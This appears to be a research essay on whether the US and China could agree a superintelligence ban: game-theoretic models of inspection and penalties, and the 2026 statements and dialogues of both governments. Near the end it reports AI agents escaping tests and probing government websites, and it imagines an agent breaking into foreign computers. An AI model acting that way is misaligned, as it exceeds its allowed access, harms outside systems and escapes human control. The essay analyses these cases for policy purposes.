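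If the inference holds, disagreement about whether an escaped system would kill everyone or only do terrible damage is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than disagreement about which system would be the first to escape. States could agree on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, but going slightly over it would probably cause no disaster, so the danger alone would not keep them within it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need deliberate enforcement. Still, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there isn't one, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

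### How good inspection has to be

Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty on superintelligence could work with inspection that is "far from perfect". They say the race is an assurance game, so a state would break the treaty only if it thought its rival was probably breaking it. Inspectors would therefore have to raise each state's confidence in its rival's compliance above its critical trust, the level at which it would comply too. That level is always below certainty.

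Inspections can be imperfect, but how imperfect depends on how confident each state is at the start that the other isn't racing. Suppose inspectors catch a racing state with some fixed probability and never raise a false alarm. Each time they find nothing, the other state's confidence goes up. The table shows how reliable inspectors must be for one clean report to raise a state's confidence above its critical trust.

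| Situation | Critical trust | Detection needed if trust starts at 40% | Detection needed if trust starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control risk 15% | 89% | 92% | 99% |
| Control risk 30% | 41% | 5% | 84% |
| Control risk 30%, defeat as bad as catastrophe | 68% | 68% | 95% |
| Control risk 50% | 19% | none | 51% |

Critical trust can rise as the gap in value between joint restraint and a joint race widens, whereas Katzke and Futerman claim that it falls. At a control risk of 30 per cent, making defeat as bad as catastrophe widens the gap from 0.85 to 1.55 and raises critical trust from 41 to 68 per cent. This case matters because their argument assumes that states consider defeat and extinction equally bad.

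They also suggest that both states might only need to show that they are reliably rational. But a rational state will still race if it doubts its rival, and a rational state that is optimistic will race regardless.

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, so inspection has to deter cheating by giving the other state time to respond. At a control risk of 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.85 to a state that cheats, but only 0.375 if the other state finds out early enough to join the race on equal terms. Joint restraint is worth 0.6, so the threat of a joint race is enough to deter cheating when the chance of early detection is above 53 per cent. Below that, the treaty needs some other penalty.

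In a game of chicken, a state cannot deter its rival by threatening to race too. Once the rival is racing, the state does better to stay out, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat. A treaty can then bind both states only if it relies on penalties that a compliant state would be willing to impose, such as sanctions.

| Game | What inspection must achieve | What penalties must achieve |
|---|---|---|
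| Prisoner's dilemma | Catch cheating early enough for a response | Make racing alone worth less than joint restraint |
| Assurance | Raise each state's confidence above its critical trust | Nothing, as long as both states keep the same beliefs |
| Chicken | Catch cheating early enough for a response | Make racing alone unattractive without relying on a threat to join the race |
| Harmony | Nothing | Nothing |

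Detecting a violation helps only if the states harmed by it respond. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a government behaved this way in a race to superintelligence, even excellent inspections would neither deter cheating nor protect the states that complied.

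### What inspectors see besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, agree with Katzke and Futerman that monitoring need not be perfect. They show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In their view, agreements fail because inspections reveal too much beyond compliance.

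In their model, one state decides whether to arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming. It must also reveal so little of military value that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of monitoring does both, the states can't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

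Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had given up its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspectors entering shipyards. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections in the rare cases where they seemed to reveal little sensitive information.

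Katzke and Futerman reply that a ban on superintelligence would be one of the easier cases. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which argues that control of technologies with both civilian and military uses works best when outsiders can tell the two uses apart and the technology isn't integrated into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that a state could keep these separate from the computers that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could supply further evidence.

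Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden system. Inspectors would have to examine what the chips are running, which might also reveal how advanced the country's methods are and how much computing power it could use for war. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with much less computing power.

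Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that a ban on superintelligence would need unusually close monitoring. The more a state could gain by cheating, the closer the monitoring must be, which is why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a limit of zero. A complete ban on superintelligence is an extreme case of a limit of zero, because superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage.

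Katzke and Futerman think that states would accept having some secrets exposed because the treaty would be worth so much to them. Their point has some force, since in Coe and Vaynman's model a more harmful conflict leaves more room for intrusive monitoring. But fear also gives the monitoring state a stronger motive to misuse what it finds. In the earlier example, a control risk of 30 per cent made it worthwhile to sabotage a racing rival with only a one-in-three chance of success. A list of the rival's data centres, with their power supplies and security arrangements, would raise that chance. A state that feared such an attack might refuse inspectors even if it did not intend to race.

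### Beliefs that change after the signing

Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement, because no state would want superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others were holding back. Once leaders on both sides understood the danger, the prospect of war might be "enforcement enough". This holds only as long as both governments see the danger the same way. A new leader might think it exaggerated, or engineers might report that they had solved the control problem. A government that came to believe either would gain by racing alone, and it would have every reason to hide its change of mind.

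Small annual risks of this kind add up. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming an optimist. After ten years, the chance that both are still pessimists is about 36 per cent. A government that is still pessimistic would put the chance that its rival is too at about 60 per cent. That is more than the 41 per cent it needs to keep to the treaty in the basic case, but less than the 68 per cent it needs if it dreads defeat as much as catastrophe. In the second case, it would abandon the treaty even if its rival were still a pessimist.

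Political change can also make agreements possible. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control. A newly frightened government might replace a confident one. But a treaty between two states is more vulnerable to political change than these examples suggest, because it lasts only if both governments stay frightened.

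Penalties are therefore insurance. They make no difference while both states are afraid, since neither wants to race if the other holds back. If one state becomes optimistic, the penalties may keep it from racing alone.

Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it. If a country would lose more in trade than it would gain by staying out, it wants to join as long as it expects others to do so, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Such restrictions would be harder to use against the United States or China, because any country that stopped trading with either would also badly hurt itself. But two frightened governments could still agree on penalties at the outset, when neither expects to face them. A government that had already become optimistic would have good reason to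 refuse.

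## What the United States and China appear to believe

A treaty between the United States and China would need strong penalties if either government were confident it could control a superintelligence, but mutual reassurance might be enough if both doubted it. Governments don't announce how likely they think they are to lose control, so outsiders have to infer this from speeches, policies and negotiations.

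### What would count as evidence

Public warnings about AI are weak evidence that a government is afraid of it. A government that planned to race would also have reason to issue them, because it gains if its rival becomes frightened and stops. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be pessimistic or optimistic about controlling superintelligence. If 90 per cent of pessimistic governments and 80 per cent of optimistic ones would warn of AI's dangers, a warning raises the probability that the government is pessimistic from 50 to only 53 per cent.

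Inviting foreign inspectors is much better evidence. If 40 per cent of pessimists would do it but only 5 per cent of optimists, an invitation raises the probability of pessimism to 89 per cent. A refusal lowers it only to 39 per cent, because many pessimists would refuse as well, for fear of what inspectors might learn. (All these percentages are invented for illustration.)

Restraint is also good evidence of what a government believes when it requires the government to give up something it values. So is any admission that its own laboratories might lose control, because the temptation to race while a rival holds back depends on whether a government thinks it can control its own system. Racing is weak evidence, because a government that fears losing control will still race if it expects its rival to.

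### Winning and control in Washington

After a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a public argument about AI and extinction, President Trump was asked about the danger on 10 September 2026. He answered that the United States would always have some means of stopping a robot it didn't like, according to *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, a report by the Argentine news outlet El Destape. Three days later in Ireland, he told reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, add that he thought winning would help to address the risks.

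On 14 September, Trump called the warnings a hoax. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he said during a telephone call with the head of the chip company Nvidia that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". On 26 September, CBS News reported him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

These remarks are more informative than general enthusiasm for AI because several are about whether people will stay in control. A president who believed them would think there was almost no risk of losing control of an American system. If he also valued winning above a shared halt, he would want to race whatever China did. His government would then have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, or of deadlock if he saw little value in a shared halt.

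Trump's mockery of the danger is a further reason to take his confidence seriously, because a government that feared AI would have good reason to tell its rival. But he was also speaking to American voters and investors in an election year, and he may care more about what they hear than about what Beijing concludes. Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, doesn't think the US government considers AI free of risk, but she thinks its first concern with China is competition.

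By November he sounded slightly more cautious. At a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it. That would presumably include an international ban on superintelligence.

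Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, put the case for racing more bluntly. If there are going to be "killer robots", he said, he would rather they were American than Chinese. He was comparing a race that America joins (P) with one that it leaves to China (S). Players prefer P to S in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. He didn't say whether he would rather have no killer robots at all, which is the comparison that distinguishes the two games.

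Cruz's reasons were that China was not putting safety limits on its AI and was only about six months behind. If the government closed the American industry, he argued, China would catch up, pull far ahead and leave the United States without the tools to defend itself. This is an objection to the United States stopping on its own. It also sounds like the view of a state that trusts its own system more than its rival's. A robot that nobody could control would be just as dangerous if it were American, so his remark makes most sense if he expects American robots to obey Americans.

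Other American politicians prefer joint restraint. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, compared the race to driving toward a cliff, where the winner is the first to go over. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he wants to pause frontier development at home while the United States seeks an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China". He and Senator Bernie Sanders were preparing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar argues that pausing first would show China that America was serious, which makes the pause the kind of costly signal Kydd describes. He also thinks it would slow China down, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. If he is right, holding back alone is less dangerous than in the usual payoff tables. But he speaks for only part of the opposition, and the administration that would negotiate a treaty rejects his premise.

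The administration's own step was the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures are some evidence that officials think American systems can go wrong. They are not evidence of willingness to hold back, because the accord is voluntary, China has no part in it, and a company could comply while developing superintelligence as fast as it liked.

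Export controls on chips don't show which view the United States holds either. They cost American companies sales, but they restrain China. A government optimistic about superintelligence would impose them to stay ahead, and a pessimistic one might impose them to keep a dangerous technology from a rival it distrusts.

### Speed and control in Beijing

Chinese leaders spoke about loss of control much more directly in the summer of 2026. On 24 June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that people could not ignore the "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. CBS News attributes a warning that month to President Xi Jinping, but it may have confused him with Li. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford University, treat a speech of 17 July as Xi's first known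 reference to loss of control of AI in particular.

Xi had already sounded more worried on 8 July, when he told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is going wrong. In the same speech, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed, he said that scientific strength and the ability to innovate were increasingly the core of a country's competitiveness.

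The best primary source on China's view is Xi's speech of 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he calls on countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control" and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, cites the second phrase as a warning that AI could escape human control.

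That is a fair reading of the words, but the rest of the speech makes it harder to know how much Xi fears this. He mentions human control in the same sentence as "abuses and malicious use", so he may have been thinking partly of people who misuse AI. He calls for better safeguards in response to rapid progress but never suggests slowing down, and he describes AI as a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". DigiChina's specialists find it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the worry that AI might pursue its own aims.

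Xi also encouraged open-source AI, which is more revealing than the warnings. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download, so a government that seriously feared losing control of its own country's models would probably be wary of releasing them this way. Xi's encouragement suggests that China's government is confident in the models of 2026, though it could still fear a superintelligence.

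Other official sources suggest different concerns. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that listed six main risks, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. He worried that "hostile forces" might spread rumours with deepfakes and that leading countries might use national security as an excuse to monopolise standards. Such fears are a reason to build better AI than the enemy has, and they do little to make racing alone less attractive.

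According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. A government could take this advice even if it thought control would be hard, because it might think it had time. In September 2026 the same newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks and that a standards committee had issued a third version of its AI safety framework. This shows that the concern has reached the officials who write rules, which is somewhat better evidence of what China believes than a speech to a foreign audience.

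Beijing has nonetheless rejected calls to slow down. Wang told CBS News that the Chinese government sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. That view has some basis in the call that drew the most attention, in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to give themselves room to pace development. China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI.

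Nobody had offered China a halt on equal terms, so its refusal doesn't show that it wants to race alone. Joint restraint is worth less to China if it preserves an American lead, as Salib argued, and even a government that was quite frightened of superintelligence might reject it on those terms. Xi's objection in his July speech to "placing one country's security over that of others" fits this explanation, but it would also be convenient for a government that hoped to catch up.

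### What the AI dialogue has produced

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government said the two had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House did not confirm this at the time. Shortly before the meeting, three American researchers travelled to China to make what *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) calls the American case on loss of control, but they went as private experts and did not speak for their government.

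The two governments announced the dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. On 25 September the White House said that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The next day China's State Council announced the same arrangements, but the English version of its announcement used "AI" wherever the White House had written "SI". Yet according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology super intelligence.

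Since "SI" is only the administration's name for AI, the dialogue need not discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

Both governments expected another exchange in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in a speech early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two sides would share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Before leaving for China, he said the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

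Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent reported the most definite result, telling CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's version is broader and less specific. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement.

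Neither account mentions a limit on training or a right of inspection. The military promise covers what people let AI systems do, so a state could keep it and still race to build the most powerful system it can. The promise may also be hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies. If leaving the decision to a machine saves time in battle, each side gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a human officer made the decision.

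The incident channel is closer to a common aversion in Stein's sense. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers. Neither government would want the accident mistaken for an attack, so Washington would have an immediate reason to warn Beijing. Washington would have less reason to report a near miss that never left an American laboratory, because nobody abroad would notice it and reporting it would be embarrassing. If the two governments told each other about such near misses, they would reveal doubts about their own systems, which a general exchange of views doesn't require.

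The modest results don't prove that either government is unwilling to do more. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argued in June that neither side yet had institutions with both the technical capacity to evaluate models and authority over national security. Without such institutions, even two pessimists might achieve little in two months. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a grand agreement or a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach the Chinese government and companies. She told CBS News that the two countries could start with cybersecurity practices, terrorist misuse and low-level technical talks. These would be useful in any of the four games, so agreeing to them would not show which game the countries are in.

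### Doubts inside the laboratories

The clearest doubts about American systems have come from the companies that build them. During 2026, developers disclosed several cases in which AI agents broke out of tests or attacked outside computers, and some of these developers suspended part of their work. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. A company that pauses loses time against its competitors, so a pause is stronger evidence of doubt than a speech. But a company could pause briefly and still be confident that its engineers will soon fix the fault.

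These doubts can influence a government only if its leaders believe them. Trump instead asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, apparently to cast doubt on their motives. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, thought the companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He advised Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to The Straits Times. Sacks pointed out that companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

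Sacks's advice would make sense if a dangerous model mostly harmed the company that built it. But if losing control would ruin everyone, a company that stopped alone would still be exposed to its competitors' systems, so it would need the coordination Amodei was asking for. Sacks's reply suggests that the incidents had not convinced him that everyone was in danger, though he may just as well have distrusted Amodei.

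Officials in Beijing could conclude from the same incidents only that American companies are careless. Chinese developers and scientists have shown some signs of caution, though these are not statements of government policy. AI Safety in China reported in September that one company had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, wrote that the "hidden danger of human extinction" was growing by the day.

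Surveys provide even less evidence of what the two governments believe. The researchers' survey published in September 2026, the expert panel of May and June 2026 and the American poll that Roussel and colleagues cite all covered AI in general, not the chance that a system built by the respondent's own country would escape control.

The respondents also don't decide whether to race. Leaders may consult a few trusted advisers whose views are far from the median. Public opinion could still push an elected government toward restraint by making restraint popular, but that wouldn't necessarily change what the government believes.

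### Two readings of the same conduct

Most of this conduct fits two different explanations. Leaders may expect to keep control of their systems and want to win, or they may doubt that anyone can control a superintelligence but distrust the rival too much to hold back. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore, quoted by CBS News, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma in which each country accelerates "to avoid falling victim to the other". But fear of the other country can drive states just as strongly in an assurance game, so it doesn't show that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

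Some future events would separate confident leaders from doubtful ones.

| What might happen | Leaders who expect to keep control | Leaders who doubt control and distrust the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival offers a halt on equal terms with reliable inspection | Refuse, or accept and look for ways to cheat | Accept, unless inspection would expose too many secrets |
| One of their own laboratories has a near miss | Treat it as a fault to repair | Disclose it and ask the rival to be equally open |
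| Their lead over the rival grows | Use it to win sooner | Spend part of it on slower, safer development |
| Their engineers report that they have solved control | Carry on as before | Lose interest in a treaty |

An offer of inspection on equal terms would be the best test of what either government believes, and neither is known to have made one. For now, Trump's remarks suggest confidence more than doubt about controlling superintelligence. Xi's warnings fit doubt somewhat better, but China has given up little by making them, and its support for rapid development and open models fits confidence.

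The two governments may hold different beliefs. If American leaders are optimists and Chinese leaders are pessimists, China will race only because it expects the United States to. The Chinese speed that alarms Cruz would then be partly a response to American policy.

### Whether either government is racing to superintelligence

Both accounts may credit the governments with a goal they don't have. In his July speech, Xi spoke about economic growth, industrial applications, training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system, but did not mention superintelligence. Trump often talks about winning, but a country can lead in AI by having better chips, more customers and better weapons. Both leaders could have said these things without wanting a machine far beyond human control.

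If this is right, the governments might lose less from a ban on superintelligence than the usual payoff tables show, because they would be giving up something they weren't seeking. They would still have to agree on where ordinary AI ends, and each would worry that the other was using its ordinary programme to get close to the limit.

The companies are a bigger problem for this view. Several American developers do aim at superintelligence, and they can continue if the government refuses to restrain them. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could stay in control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. A state can therefore be in a race to superintelligence that its leaders did not choose, and its rival has to respond to the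 laboratories' work as well as the president's intentions.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", an approach that doesn't depend on which account is correct. Each country would keep developing AI while reducing the risks, because it considered this essential to its own security whatever the other did. For safety measures that barely slow development, this is a game of harmony, and the two governments need neither trust nor a treaty. But a measure that meant giving up the lead would bring back the original choice, and a government that took it alone would risk its rival carrying on.
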